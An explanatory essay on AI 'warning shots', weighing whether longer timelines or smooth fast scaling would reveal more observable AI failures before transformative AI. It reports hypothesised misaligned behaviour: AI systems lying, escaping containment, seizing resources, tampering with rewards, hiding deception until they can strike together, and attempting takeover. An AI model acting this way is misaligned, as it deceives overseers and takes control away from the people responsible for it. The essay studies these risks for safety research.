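# Warning Shots and Observable AI Failures Before Transformative AI

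## What a warning shot is, and what the dispute is about

In writing on AI safety, a warning shot is an AI system failure serious enough to alert people to a much larger danger but small enough to leave them time to act. *What is a "warning shot"?*, on AISafety.info, traces the term's use in this field to a 2019 essay by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. It gives the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which marked a turning point in how the American public saw nuclear risk, as a parallel from another industry.

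Researchers disagree about whether such failures will occur in AI and whether people will make good use of them. The question is whether a longer run-up to very powerful AI would bring more warnings and more learning from them, or whether fast but smooth progress would bring just as many. The answer bears on whether short timelines make catastrophe more likely, because a common argument against haste is that it leaves people less time to see smaller failures and correct course.

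### Timelines and takeoffs

The run-up ends with transformative AI, which the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy defines as AI that brings about a transition comparable to or greater than the agricultural or industrial revolution (Muehlhauser, 2019, *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"*). A timeline is the calendar time from now until such AI exists. A short timeline is a few years and a long one is a decade or more.

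A takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level to far beyond it. Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* models this period, and he calls a takeoff of a month fast and one of 50 years slow. His main measure is the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate all of them, with tasks weighted by what people earned doing them in 2020. This measure starts before AI reaches human level, so he may count as takeoff a year that others count as part of the timeline before it. Davidson also reports Christiano's economic definition, under which a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year.

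Davidson distinguishes a takeoff in AI's capabilities from a takeoff in its effects. Regulation could keep very capable systems out of the economy for decades, so that their effects lag far behind their capabilities. It could also keep AI's economic effect near zero until a misaligned system, one that pursues aims its developers did not intend, took power by force and the effects arrived all at once.

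Smooth scaling is progress in which each generation of systems is only moderately more capable than the last. Such progress can be fast or slow. *Davidson on takeoff speeds*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, compares smooth but fast progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is steep even though no point is much higher than the point a millimeter away. Davidson forecasts this kind of progress, with about three years between AI that can do 20% of human jobs, by economic value, and AI that can do all of them, and significantly superhuman systems within a year after that.

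Timeline and takeoff can combine in four ways.

| | Slow takeoff | Fast takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| **Short timeline** | Human-level AI arrives within a few years, then takes years more to go far beyond. Weak systems have little time to fail in public; strong ones have more. | Human-level AI arrives within a few years and goes far beyond within months. Systems of every strength have little time to fail in public. |
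| **Long timeline** | Weak systems are in use for a decade or more, and strong ones for years after that. Both have time to fail in public. | Weak systems are in use for a decade or more, then capability climbs within months. Early failures may be many, but few come from systems near human level. |

A long timeline with a slow takeoff looks best on time alone, but Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in a passage reproduced in *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond* that many at the company think the safest combination is a short timeline with a slow takeoff. He wrote that a short timeline seems more amenable to coordination and more likely to lead to a slow takeoff, because less of a compute overhang has built up. A compute overhang is unused computing power that someone could suddenly put into AI, causing a jump in capability. Davidson expects that, for a given amount of training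 needed to reach human-level AI, a faster takeoff will go with a later arrival, since the earlier systems do less to speed up research. Timeline and takeoff speed are separate by definition, but they may well be correlated.

OpenAI's plans assume that people learn from weak systems. *Planning for AGI and beyond* says the company deploys less powerful versions first so that developers don't have only one chance to get it right.

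The deadline for a warning may fall earlier than any of these dates. In *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020), Kokotajlo argued that forecasters should care about the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk. He thought it could come years before AI visibly speeds up the economy, for instance because taking over a government might be quicker than rebuilding the world's industry. The point of no return arrives when AI gains decisive capabilities, which would let an AI system, or whoever controls it, cause irreversible harm.

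### A ladder of severity

Writers use the term "warning shot" for very different events. Their definitions can be roughly ordered from loosest to strictest.

The lowest level of warning shot is a laboratory result that alarms researchers. In the usual example, researchers rewarded an AI agent for points in a boat-racing video game, and the agent drove in circles collecting them without finishing the race. One critic, commenting on Evan Hubinger's essay *Homogeneity vs heterogeneity in AI takeoff scenarios*, counted this as a minor warning shot about badly chosen rewards. The critic's test was whether a result could create consensus among experts, and a fault that developers catch during training could do that.

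The next level requires obvious harm in the real world. Hubinger wanted an example of a deployed system that did damage before anyone caught it. He compared the gap between the two levels to the difference between studying reactor meltdowns in a laboratory and having Chernobyl to point to. An AI assistant that threatens or manipulates its users would qualify. *Preparing for a warning shot* defines a warning shot as a public display of misalignment that falls short of existential catastrophe, and most such cases would probably qualify too.

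Stricter definitions require deaths or large financial losses. Another participant in the same discussion had assumed that a warning shot would have to involve a death or millions of dollars in losses, because evidence of danger is already plentiful and a warning shot alarms people whom that evidence has not persuaded. An AI system that tricks a chief executive into handing over the company's money would meet this standard. Other thresholds are much higher. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* cites a forecasting study that asked about events with 100,000 deaths or more than $10 billion in damage, and the EA Forum wiki entry *Warning shot* reserves the term for a global catastrophe that raises concern about worse ones. The wiki uses "warning sign" for milder events with the same effect, but notes that people often use the terms interchangeably.

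The strictest definitions require a failed attempt to take over. Kokotajlo (2020), in *What are the most plausible AI safety warning shot scenarios*, imagined a system about as clever as a very smart politician that escapes and tries to conquer the world but takes over only North Korea.

This last rung does not quite fit the same scale as the others. The lower three rank events by how far from the laboratory the failure occurred and how much damage it did, whereas a failed takeover counts because it so closely resembles the outcome people fear. AISafety.info gives the example of a misaligned system that tries to seize a data center and is stopped before it does significant harm. That would do less damage, in money and lives, than a large fraud, but it would be much better evidence of what the system was trying to do. The site accordingly distinguishes a broad sense of the term, which includes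 a break-out detected in time, from a narrow sense that requires disastrous consequences.

### How the rungs produce disagreement

Much of the apparent disagreement over whether warnings will come is about how high on this ladder an event must be to count as one. For his question, Kokotajlo counted as a warning shot only an event that would change the minds of more than half of the relevant people who were then skeptical or dismissive of existential risk from AI. He thought such events implausible because he saw only a narrow range of ability between a system too weak to frighten anyone and one too clever to fail at takeover, and because a system in that range would probably recognize its position and wait. He put the chance of a system gambling anyway at about 5%.

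One commenter called this a high bar and thought COVID-19 would probably fail to clear it, even as a warning about pandemics. AISafety.info, which defines the term more loosely, suggests that COVID-19 could count as a warning shot for pandemics. With a more ordinary bar, the commenter expected plenty of warnings, such as AI employees embezzling, AI assistants threatening their users, and AI soldiers deserting. Kokotajlo granted that smaller failures like these would be much more viable candidates if the test were persuading a tenth of skeptics rather than half. He also accepted that a series of minor events might persuade people even if no single event could.

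Hubinger's exchange with his critic went the same way. Hubinger had written that a warning shot for deception was unlikely, and the critic disagreed. The critic turned out to be counting deceptive systems that developers find during training. Hubinger replied that his argument did not affect the odds of a warning shot in that sense, and that much of their disagreement might come from understanding the term differently. For a time, the critic considered dropping the label and speaking only of "evidence".

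Once the terms were clear, Hubinger and the critic still disagreed about how AI systems would behave. Hubinger expected deployed deceptive systems to coordinate and hold back until they could all act at once. The critic saw no reason why a system able to deceive must also be able to hide its deception.

Defining a warning shot by its audience's reaction creates another problem. If an event counts as a warning shot only when it changes minds, it makes no sense to ask whether people will ignore warning shots. In the forecasting study, skeptics would have raised their estimate of the risk only from 0.10% to 0.25% even after incidents escalated to 100,000 deaths or $10 billion in damage. By Kokotajlo's 2020 test, a disaster on that scale might not count as a warning shot. In a later essay, he proposed defining a slow takeoff partly by the presence of smaller failures that people can learn from,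 which similarly makes the claim that slow takeoffs bring more warnings true by definition.

A warning shot is easier to define by the event than by the reaction to it. An observable failure is any harmful or unauthorized behavior of an AI system that people outside the developer can learn about. A warning shot is an observable failure, short of irreversible catastrophe, that gives evidence of a much larger danger. Events on any rung can qualify, including a laboratory result if the developer publishes it or someone else finds out. People can still disagree about how much a given event proves, and the AI agent incidents of 2026 have given them actual cases to argue about. The definition also does not answer the objection that the usual demand for a warning is circular, which the essayist Gwern makes in a passage quoted in a comment under *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*.

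The term "warning shot" fits AI accidents poorly, as a reader of Kokotajlo's essay pointed out. In the original sense, a warning shot is fired deliberately to communicate a threat, but AI accidents are not deliberate. Kokotajlo agreed that the connotation was wrong, but people still use the term.

### From failure to response

For a warning to reduce the danger, a failure has to happen and become known outside the company or laboratory where it occurred. People then have to attribute it to AI and understand what it implies, and a response has to come before decisive capabilities arrive.

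The chain fails if any one link breaks. The 2026 essay *Warning shots for AI existential risk* uses a finer list of eight criteria that fits these links fairly well. The event must be likely, surprising, timely, and visceral and sudden enough for people to notice. People must also attribute it to AI, it must provoke hostility to further AI development, and a workable policy must be ready. One of the essay's cases is a pandemic that someone starts with AI's help. Everyone would notice the pandemic, but the chain could fail when people try to work out its cause. Scientists still dispute the origin of COVID-19, and a pathogen designed with AI might carry no trace of AI's role.

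The final link depends on the response lag, the time from a warning to a measure in force that addresses its cause. If the failure occurs at date *W*, the lag is *L*, and decisive capabilities arrive at date *D*, the response is in time only when *W* + *L* is earlier than *D*. A two-year lag is short enough if the warning comes five years before *D*, but too long if it comes eighteen months before. The lag includes any months in which a developer keeps the failure secret. It also varies greatly with the measure, since a company can withdraw a product within days but a law usually takes years. Davidson writes that, other things equal, a faster takeoff leaves less time to respond and fewer people paying attention.

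Four positions on warning shots differ over which of these links will hold.

- People who expect longer timelines to bring more warnings doubt that, in a short run-up, enough failures will happen or the response will come in time.
- Those who point to smooth scaling dispute that the number of failures depends on the calendar, since they expect each generation of systems to show its faults however quickly the next one follows.
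- Hubinger and others who expect a treacherous turn, in which a misaligned system behaves well while it is weak and acts against people once it expects to succeed, deny that the failure that matters most will happen early enough for anyone to observe it.
- The remaining position, which *Warning shots for AI existential risk* represents, allows that alarming events may well occur and disputes that people will blame AI for them, respond with effective restraints, or do so before the chance has passed.

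## The case that longer timelines bring more warnings

People who expect a longer timeline to bring more warnings argue that an AI system can fail in public only while people are using it, so each extra year before decisive capabilities arrive gives weaker systems more time to fail where outsiders will notice. Rare faults in particular need heavy use to show. If a system does something alarming once in ten million conversations, its developer's tests will probably miss it, but a few years of ordinary use will produce it many times.

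With more time, a wider range of people will also experience AI failures. The early users of a new AI product are mostly enthusiasts who expect it to make mistakes. A decade later the same kind of product may be advising patients, screening job applicants and moving money, and its failures will reach people who never chose to use AI and who can complain, sue or write to a legislator. Someone who fears losing a job to AI may back the same restraints as someone who fears an AI takeover. Public worry has slowed nuclear power, human gene editing and, in Europe, genetically modified crops, though those fears were not always about humanity's survival.

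A longer timeline also leaves more time to act on warnings. Suppose the response lag is three years. If decisive capabilities are five years away, only warnings from the first two years can produce a response in time, and there is room for one round of response. If they are fifteen years away, warnings from the first twelve years can, and there is room for five rounds, each of which can correct mistakes made in the one before. Tripling the timeline therefore makes the window for useful warnings six times as long. This argument holds even if failures are no more frequent per year on a long timeline, but it assumes that the lag stays the same and that lessons from early systems still apply to later ones.

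### Who would do the learning

Longer timelines would most obviously benefit researchers, who need time to reproduce a failure, find its cause and check whether a fix still works on the next generation of systems. There would also be more researchers. The effective altruism community has supplied much of the money and staff for AI safety work. *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough note from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, estimates that this community has grown 10–25% a year. At those rates it would be two to six times as large at the end of 2035 as at the end of 2027.

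Courts learn more slowly. A writer in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, observes that judges facing novel AI cases have good reason to take their time and hear from many experts. But the writer adds that while judges deliberate, AI systems improve, companies build them into their businesses and investors commit enormous sums, all of which can influence how the cases come out. Extra years therefore give courts time to understand the technology, though it can also become harder to restrict in the meantime.

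Insurers have a more direct interest in small failures because they pay for them. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes insurance as one of the most effective safety regulators in the United States for every transformative technology since steam. An insurer needs a record of losses before it can price a risk, and for AI that record is still short. According to EconoFact, some insurers have responded by excluding certain AI incidents from their policies, while others have begun to sell AI-specific cover, most of it fairly limited. Exclusions may be hard to enforce when nobody can prove that AI played a part in an incident such as a cyberattack. The same difficulty of attribution can stop people from understanding a warning.

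Even insurers' retreat from covering AI could act as a restraint. Companies have so far behaved as if the benefits of AI outweighed the liability, and Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* raises the possibility that broad exclusions would change that calculation. Insurers fear a flood of claims over things that chatbots have made up. These failures are minor by the standards of the AI risk debate, but they have already changed how insurers behave, without any disaster or new law.

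Legislatures and regulators are the hardest case. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Skynet Isn't Sci-Fi* describes how scholars once denied that stones could fall from the sky, until the evidence became overwhelming. The essay distinguishes failures of detection, in which officials don't recognize a danger, from failures of action, in which they know of it but delay, dilute or block the response. More years of observable failures should help a good deal with detection, but they help with action only if officials failed to act because they lacked evidence or time, which often isn't the reason.

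### Early warnings and late ones

In his 2021 report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith explained why the timing of warnings matters. He focuses on strategically aware AI agents, which understand themselves and the world well enough to see that power would help them reach their goals. He defines a warning shot as a case in which people catch and correct a comparatively weak agent of this kind that is seeking power in ways its developers did not intend, including cases that researchers deliberately provoke in a contained environment.

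If misaligned power-seeking is a real problem, Carlsmith thinks it plausible that cases of it will appear early. Weaker systems are easier to correct. They are also worse at predicting when people will catch them, so they are more likely to misbehave where they will be caught. An early agent might lie to people, break out of its container, gain access to resources without permission or tamper with its reward signals. Any of these would be evidence about the training methods that produced the agent, which developers may be about to use on stronger systems.

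He prefers early warnings to late ones, other things equal, for two reasons. First, people can control an early failure more easily. A laboratory that notices a system trying to open a Bitcoin wallet can shut it down, whereas a system that has hacked its way onto an unknown number of computers may be very difficult to remove. Second, an early failure leaves researchers and everyone else more time to work out what it implies and address the problem.

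If highly capable agents arrive soon after the first serious warning, the evidence has less chance to affect research and decisions. Carlsmith notes that product recalls would still be quick, so a compressed schedule mainly leaves less time for slower responses, such as finding out why a training method produces deceptive agents, developing a better one and persuading competitors to adopt it.

There is a limit to how early a useful warning can come. Carlsmith points out that the most worrying behavior, in which a system acts well during testing while planning to seek power once deployed, requires a fairly sophisticated system that can, among other things, tell testing from deployment. He did not think that false statements by GPT-3, a language model from 2020, were an example of this. Ten years of unsophisticated chatbots would therefore produce many failures but very little evidence of this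 behavior. A longer timeline helps only to the extent that it lengthens the period between the first strategically aware agents and decisive capabilities.

Carlsmith also rejected the stronger claim that gradual progress makes warnings sufficient. He quoted the researcher Ben Garfinkel, who argued in 2020 that if progress is gradual, people should notice a real problem well before it becomes catastrophic and presumably won't continue with systems that keep failing. Carlsmith called relying on this overoptimistic. More capable systems may give fewer warnings whether or not they are safer, and developers may correct the behavior they saw without fixing its cause. For example, a developer who penalizes a system for lying may only teach it to avoid lies that people would detect.

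### Why a late arrival may also be a gradual one

The most useful warnings come near the end of the run-up to transformative AI, so the case that longer timelines bring more warnings is much stronger if a later arrival also means a slower takeoff. Forethought argues in a note that later arrival probably does mean a slower takeoff. The note compares three dates by which AI might do all AI research and development without people.

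| Full automation by the end of | What society has seen by then | What probably follows |
|---|---|---|
| **2027** | A world much like that of early 2026. Governments and industries other than software make limited use of AI. There are no binding international agreements on transformative AI and no major US government investment in safety research. | Rapid gains in capability, driven largely by software |
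| **2035** | A decade in which AI at or above the early-2026 level has spread through the economy. Institutions have grown used to it, and effects such as AI propaganda, faster science and greater biological risk have begun to appear. | Slower progress than in the 2027 case |
| **2045** | AI has been deeply integrated into the economy and society for some time. Safety researchers have had about 20 more years to study the transition. | Slower progress still, perhaps with a period in which people can put large amounts of human-level AI labor to use |

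Forethought argues that with longer timelines, institutions will have more experience of AI and more "advance warning" of problems before they need solutions in place, though it does not forecast how many accidents each scenario would contain. It expects this to help most with dangers that nearly everyone would want to prevent if they saw them coming, such as pandemics and war, and somewhat less with threats to public knowledge and human values. It would also help against AI takeover, because the most promising defenses use weaker, trusted AI systems to monitor and constrain stronger ones, and these defenses work less well if capability jumps suddenly.

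The first reason for linking late arrival to slow takeoff is that AI could speed up its own improvement through several feedback loops, which run at different speeds. It could write better software, design better chips or expand chip production, and companies will probably automate the faster loops first. If better software alone can produce explosive progress, takeoff comes early and moves quickly. If it can't, takeoff comes later and moves more slowly, because it has to wait for chip design or chip production, which take longer to automate and have longer cycles.

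The second reason is that long timelines and slow progress past human level could have the same cause. If each increase in intelligence is difficult, expensive or slow to achieve, AI will take longer both to reach human level and to go far beyond it.

Davidson expects the opposite, but only if the training requirement is held fixed, whereas Forethought lets the overall difficulty of developing AI vary. Someone who learns only that AI has arrived late should infer that progress is hard, and so expect a slower takeoff. That inference is weaker if the delay has another cause, such as a shortage of money or a government ban. A ban could even create a compute overhang.

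People who want to delay AI therefore also have to arrange a slow takeoff. *AI 2040: Plan A* (2026), a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit where Kokotajlo works, recommends a way to do this. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, from 2030 to 2040. Thomas Larsen, one of the writers, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that development would take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year". Several companies in several countries would scale up slowly under an agreement that each side could verify. They would disclose everything except the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained system, so that outsiders could check their work.

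Such disclosure would make many internal failures observable, which might produce more warnings than the extra ten years would. Kokotajlo argued to Axios that delay gives society more time to prepare and to solve the problems. In 2020 he had doubted that a convincing warning shot was plausible, and this argument doesn't depend on one.

### How much of the benefit comes from warnings

Few people have put numbers on the relationship between timelines and risk. Lifland (2022) had found no earlier survey on this, so in *Forecasting thread* he asked readers of the forums LessWrong and the EA Forum for their estimates. He also gave his own estimates, which he labeled exploratory, of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe, depending on when artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives.

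| AGI arrives | Chance of arrival in this period | Chance of catastrophe if it does |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | 1% | 65% |
| 2025–2030 | 8% | 60% |
| 2030–2040 | 28% | 55% |
| 2040–2060 | 25% | 50% |
| After 2060 | 38% | 45% |

The risk is 15 percentage points lower for an arrival after 2060 than for one in 2025–2030. Judging by Lifland's reasoning, warning shots account for only a small part of that difference. He divided his 50% chance of success among three kinds of world. In the first, worth 10 points, aligning AI with human aims is fairly easy, and timelines hardly matter. In the second, worth 20, people succeed mainly through hard technical work. He guessed that extra time matters most in this world because it allows more research and a larger field. Governance and coordination slow development enough to make a large difference only in the third, also worth 20.

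He discussed warning shots only for the third of his three kinds of world. He was unsure whether longer timelines would help there, since by then the leading developers might not care about alignment. He settled on "slightly positive" because longer timelines probably go with more warning shots, but he did not estimate the effect of warning shots separately.

Another set of figures falls more steeply with later arrival. After the thread appeared, Kokotajlo reported that it had become a question on the forecasting site Metaculus. Metaculus' *How does the level of existential risk posed by AGI depend on* (2022) lists a 50% risk if AGI arrives before 2030, 28% for the 2030s, 16% for 2040–2059 and 15% for the rest of the century. The column is headed "My Prediction", so these may be one person's figures rather than the community's, and they come without reasons. They suggest that some forecasters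 expect extra time to reduce the risk much more than Lifland did, but they don't show whether those forecasters expect the reduction to come from warnings, research or something else.

### The price of the extra years

Longer timelines expose people to other dangers for longer. Forethought concedes that the years before superintelligence may be unusually dangerous, because early AI could make engineered pandemics easier and because great powers may be tempted to fight before one of them pulls ahead. Two of its contributors separately guessed the chance of avoiding such catastrophes over the next century, assuming no AI takeover. One guessed 97% if AI research is automated by 2027 and 95% if that happens by 2045. The other guessed 98.5% and 95.5%.

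*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) treats the same trade-off more formally. It separates state risks, which accumulate for as long as the world remains vulnerable, from step risks, which come with a single event such as the first superintelligence. Nuclear war and asteroid strikes are state risks, and together they add only about 0.003 percentage points a year. The paper's guess is that the risk from AI would have been 50% if superintelligence had arrived in 2022, and that each year of alignment research lowers it by about one percentage point. On those figures, a year's delay reduces the risk from AI by about 300 times as much as it adds in state risk. The comparison is closer with step risks from other new technologies, especially engineered pandemics. Using Toby Ord's estimates, the paper puts these other step risks at about 8% this century, close to Ord's 10% for AI.

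By rough comparison, 8% spread evenly over a century is less than 0.1 percentage points a year, and Forethought's guesses imply between 0.1 and 0.2. Lifland's forecasts fall by about 0.4 points a year between the late 2020s and 2050, less than half the rate in the 2022 paper. Waiting still reduces total risk on any of these figures, but they are all guesses, and the reduction would disappear if alignment research soon ran into diminishing returns. Delay also does harm beyond existential risk, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom stresses that people keep dying in the meantime, many of whom superintelligence might have saved.

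A long timeline makes it more likely that the final systems will work differently from the ones that failed earlier, so that some lessons from those failures no longer apply. The 2022 paper similarly argues that alignment research is more useful when researchers can experiment on the kind of system that will become superintelligent. Forethought adds that today's systems may be unusually safe because they learn from human writing, and that a later kind might lack this advantage.

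The people who receive the warnings may also change. Forethought expects safety researchers to have less influence over the leading projects if timelines are long, especially if governments take control of those projects or the lead passes to China. Its contributors rated the future, assuming no takeover, as 55–90% more valuable if AI research is automated by 2035 than by 2045, mainly because of the growing influence of authoritarian governments. They also rated 2035 as 30–50% more valuable than 2027, but warned that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could have reversed their conclusions.

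Finally, warnings spread over many years can become routine. *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes*, a post on the EA Forum, accepts that a slow takeoff lets people study weaker systems before any can cause an existential catastrophe. But it contrasts slow takeoff with the first atomic bomb test and the start of a particle collider, which each had a clear threshold and an obvious moment to stop and check. When capability rises gradually, researchers may take each small step without carefully weighing its risk, and the public may likewise get used to small failures.

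## The case that fast, smooth scaling shows as many failures

Some people expect a short run-up to transformative AI to bring as many warnings as a long one. They argue that failures come from using capable systems, and that the number of years matters much less. If progress is smooth, a five-year timeline contains the same series of systems as a twenty-year one. People can deploy each generation, find its faults and apply the lessons to the next. Most of the extra fifteen years come before any system is capable enough to fail in an instructive way.

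Heavy use can reveal rare faults sooner. A fault that appears once in ten million conversations would take almost three years to show up in a product that handles 10,000 conversations a day, but would appear about ten times a day in a service that handles 100 million. Some harms still take years to develop no matter how many people use the product, such as workers gradually losing a skill that they now leave to AI.

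The history of alignment research gives some support to the idea that researchers learn little in quiet years. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, a 2023 forum post by two outsiders, presents the best case they could make for OpenAI's strategy, which they did not fully accept. It quotes Jan Leike, then an alignment researcher at the company, recalling that a few years earlier the path to AGI had seemed to be training agents from scratch in games. Such agents would have known little about human values. Large language models learn a good deal about them from human writing, which Leike thought made alignment much easier. Researchers who had spent those years preparing for game-playing agents had partly prepared for the wrong problem.

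Some early research does apply to later models. Interpretability researchers, who study how neural networks work internally, have learned from models small enough to run on a laptop. Their work is also hard to speed up by adding money or staff, because each result builds on the one before.

### Learning by release

Altman's 2023 essay for OpenAI justifies the company's release policy with this view. He wrote that most expert predictions about AI had been wrong, which makes its effects hard to plan for in advance. He therefore argued that developers should release successive systems and learn from their use. A gradual transition would let people experience the drawbacks, and let governments write rules, while the stakes were fairly low. He added that OpenAI would significantly change its plans if the dangers of release came to outweigh the benefits, for instance because releases were speeding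 up an unsafe race.

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, from early 2025, develops the argument. It argues that if AGI comes as a sudden jump, developers can only practice for it by treating today's weak systems with exaggerated caution. OpenAI took that approach with GPT-2, an early language model that it at first withheld for fear of misuse. If AGI is instead one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, developers make the next system safe by learning from the current one. People who expected a jump thought the release of ChatGPT set safety back, while those who expected continuous progress saw it as a chance to learn.

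Fortune (2025) reported that Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, objected to the burden of proof in the 2025 post, which he said tips the company towards releasing a model unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. Learning from release requires someone to decide in advance how bad a failure must be before releases stop. Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* raised a similar worry in 2023, comparing OpenAI to an oil company that promises to act once climate change becomes a crisis and then waits for a final proof that never comes.

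The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against building superintelligence, raises a more basic objection. In *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"*, it argues that if superintelligence has a decent chance of causing human extinction, people should wait to build it until they know how to avoid that. Developers can learn from a release's failures only if people survive them. The argument for smooth scaling therefore also assumes that the survivable failures of one generation resemble the fatal failures of a later one closely enough to teach people about them.

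Releasing a product can expose many faults, but it can also intensify the race between developers and leave them less time to fix those faults. One reader of *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond* thought that ChatGPT had greatly sped up competition, shortening timelines and making coordination worse.

### The compute overhang

The argument for scaling quickly relies on compute overhang, the unused capacity to train stronger systems that builds up during a pause as chips get cheaper and algorithms improve. When developers finally use that capacity, they skip the intermediate systems whose failures people could have learned from. For example, if compute per dollar doubles every two years and developers stop large training runs for ten years, the same budget then buys 32 times as much compute, and the first new system may be far stronger than the last one people saw fail.

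The 2023 post lists three ways the supply of compute could rise suddenly: a breakthrough in computing technology, a surge of capital, or the end of a ban on large training runs. Coordination would let companies move slowly through takeoff, but the post predicts that it will become harder with time. In 2023 there were only a handful of leading companies. All were Western, most were willing to support safety work, and they were easy to identify because they needed large amounts of compute.

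The same reasoning applies to withholding a finished system. If a company holds one back, a competitor may release something similar months later, and the public sees one large step where it might have seen two small ones. A leading company might therefore do best to use up the overhang, even if that shortens the timeline.

The writers conceded that a long timeline with an equally slow takeoff would be even better, so shortening the timeline is worth the downsides only if it makes a slow takeoff more likely.

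Readers disputed that link. One pointed out that nobody can simply choose a slow takeoff, because its speed depends mostly on the technology and companies control at most how soon it begins. The writers agreed that nobody can straightforwardly choose one. The same reader used invented numbers to illustrate the stakes. If takeoff is naturally fast and alignment is hard, acceleration might cut the chance of survival from 1% to 0%. If overhangs matter a great deal and alignment is only tricky, acceleration might raise it from 5% to 50%. Someone who finds the two worlds equally likely should then accelerate, but that conclusion depends entirely on the invented numbers.

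Another criticism concerned the meaning of "overhang." A reader of Altman's essay noted that in 2023 companies could still greatly increase their spending, so AGI within a few years would arrive while a large reserve of compute was still unused. Others replied that Altman probably meant the overhang that grows during a delay, since after ten idle years hardware might be so good that a small cluster could run AGI. Altman's argument works best when companies have little room left to increase their spending.

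### What time near the end is worth

Even if moving fast now slows the takeoff, it leaves less time before it, so this helps only if time during takeoff is worth more than time before. The 2023 post gives three reasons to think it is. During takeoff, safety researchers can run experiments on very powerful systems. Governments, which mostly regulate in response to events, can respond to systems that exist. The public can adapt to AI by using it and learning to combat its bad effects.

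One reader of the post estimated that a six-month pause gains six months at the current level of AI but loses three months at a later, more capable level, based on a rough guess that better algorithms contribute about as much to progress as better chips. The pause is then worthwhile only if a later month is worth less than two present ones. Another reader guessed that time in takeoff is ten times as valuable for alignment research as time before it. At that rate, the pause would lose the equivalent of 30 present months to gain six.

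These ratios can also be an argument against speeding up, since they support moving quickly while systems are too weak to study but slowing down once they are worth studying. One participant in the 2023 forum debates accepted that speeding up by a year loses only about half a year overall, and that later time is worth much more, but still thought that faster progress had probably done more harm than good since about GPT-3. By then researchers could already study deception in real models. If takeoff had begun, slowing it would have required slowing AI progress immediately.

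The value of a later month also depends on who is responding, since three extra months help a researcher far more than a legislature. A fast, smooth run-up could therefore produce as many failures as a slow one and teach engineers as much, but teach courts, insurers and governments far less.

A slower takeoff also gives companies longer to compete. In another exchange from 2023, one participant expected slow takeoffs to reduce accidents, since researchers could try solutions repeatedly, but to increase the commercial pressure to deploy unsafe models. That participant tentatively judged a long timeline with a fast takeoff safest, the opposite of Altman's choice on both counts. Another replied that a slow takeoff would bring warning shots, which would give the main developers clearer evidence of danger, improve governance and reduce the pressure to rush. The first agreed that warning shots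 would have these effects but doubted, without giving reasons, that they would outweigh the extra time for competition. They did not settle the matter, which depends on whether competitors who see the same failure slow down together. One of them added that extra time just before the dangerous systems arrive is worth much more than extra time earlier.

### Whether progress is smooth

A short timeline can include the whole series of increasingly capable systems only if there are no large jumps in capability from one system to the next. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* describes a model in which capability rises continuously with training compute and work on algorithms. Because the model assumes this continuity, its results cannot confirm it.

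Better evidence comes from the relation between compute and general capability. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI compiles from models' scores on many tests. Plotted against the logarithm of training compute, the index has looked close to a straight line across many orders of magnitude. On the slope they use, each tenfold increase in effective compute (training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms) adds about 15 points. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, and by one estimate algorithmic efficiency triples each year. Steady growth in these inputs should produce a steady rise in the index. The evidence is weaker for recent systems, because companies have published little about the compute used for models trained since 2024.

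An index of this kind is an average, so it can change steadily even when one skill improves suddenly. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help with AI research, from broad ones, which raise economic output. They think progress could speed up on tasks whose results are easy to check, such as optimizing algorithms, coding and much of mathematics, without speeding up on most other work.

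They also expect "growth spurts", in which progress jumps and then stalls on the part of the work that AI cannot improve. Suppose training a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of compute, and AI can help improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient would make training about 1.8 times as efficient overall, and making it infinitely efficient would only double overall efficiency. The stall could be useful for safety, since systems of the new strength would be in use for a while before stronger ones replaced them.

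In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) attributes AI's steady progress mainly to larger amounts of compute, and observes that over several years AI has kept becoming more intelligent as it scales. But he calls large training runs experiments whose results sometimes surprise the company, and he expects the next few years to bring further "capability jumps of equal or larger magnitude". He adds that current algorithms generally improve easily measured skills faster than others.

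For warnings, individual skills matter more than the average. As Pachocki points out, an AI system does not have to exceed people at everything to be very dangerous, only at enough things. A few skills, such as breaking into computers and planning over long periods, might be enough. If a new model is far better than its predecessor at breaking into computers, nobody has had the chance to see a slightly weaker model fail, even if the average has risen smoothly. This may already be happening in computer security. Pachocki writes that models are becoming superhuman at getting in and out of computer systems, and that people have only a narrow window to use the best models to secure critical systems.

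Uneven progress could also produce better warnings. A system that is excellent at breaking into computers but poor at judging when people will notice should get caught, and its failure would be much more alarming than anything a uniformly mediocre system could do. The worst order would be for the ability to hide misconduct to arrive before the ability to do great harm, and the index can't show which ability is arriving first.

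Progress that is smooth inside a company may reach the public in larger steps. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman warns "the world is not prepared"*, Altman suggested in a 2026 interview that OpenAI already had models beyond those it had released. Only use outside the company involves the wide range of people whose complaints, lawsuits and insurance claims turn failures into pressure.

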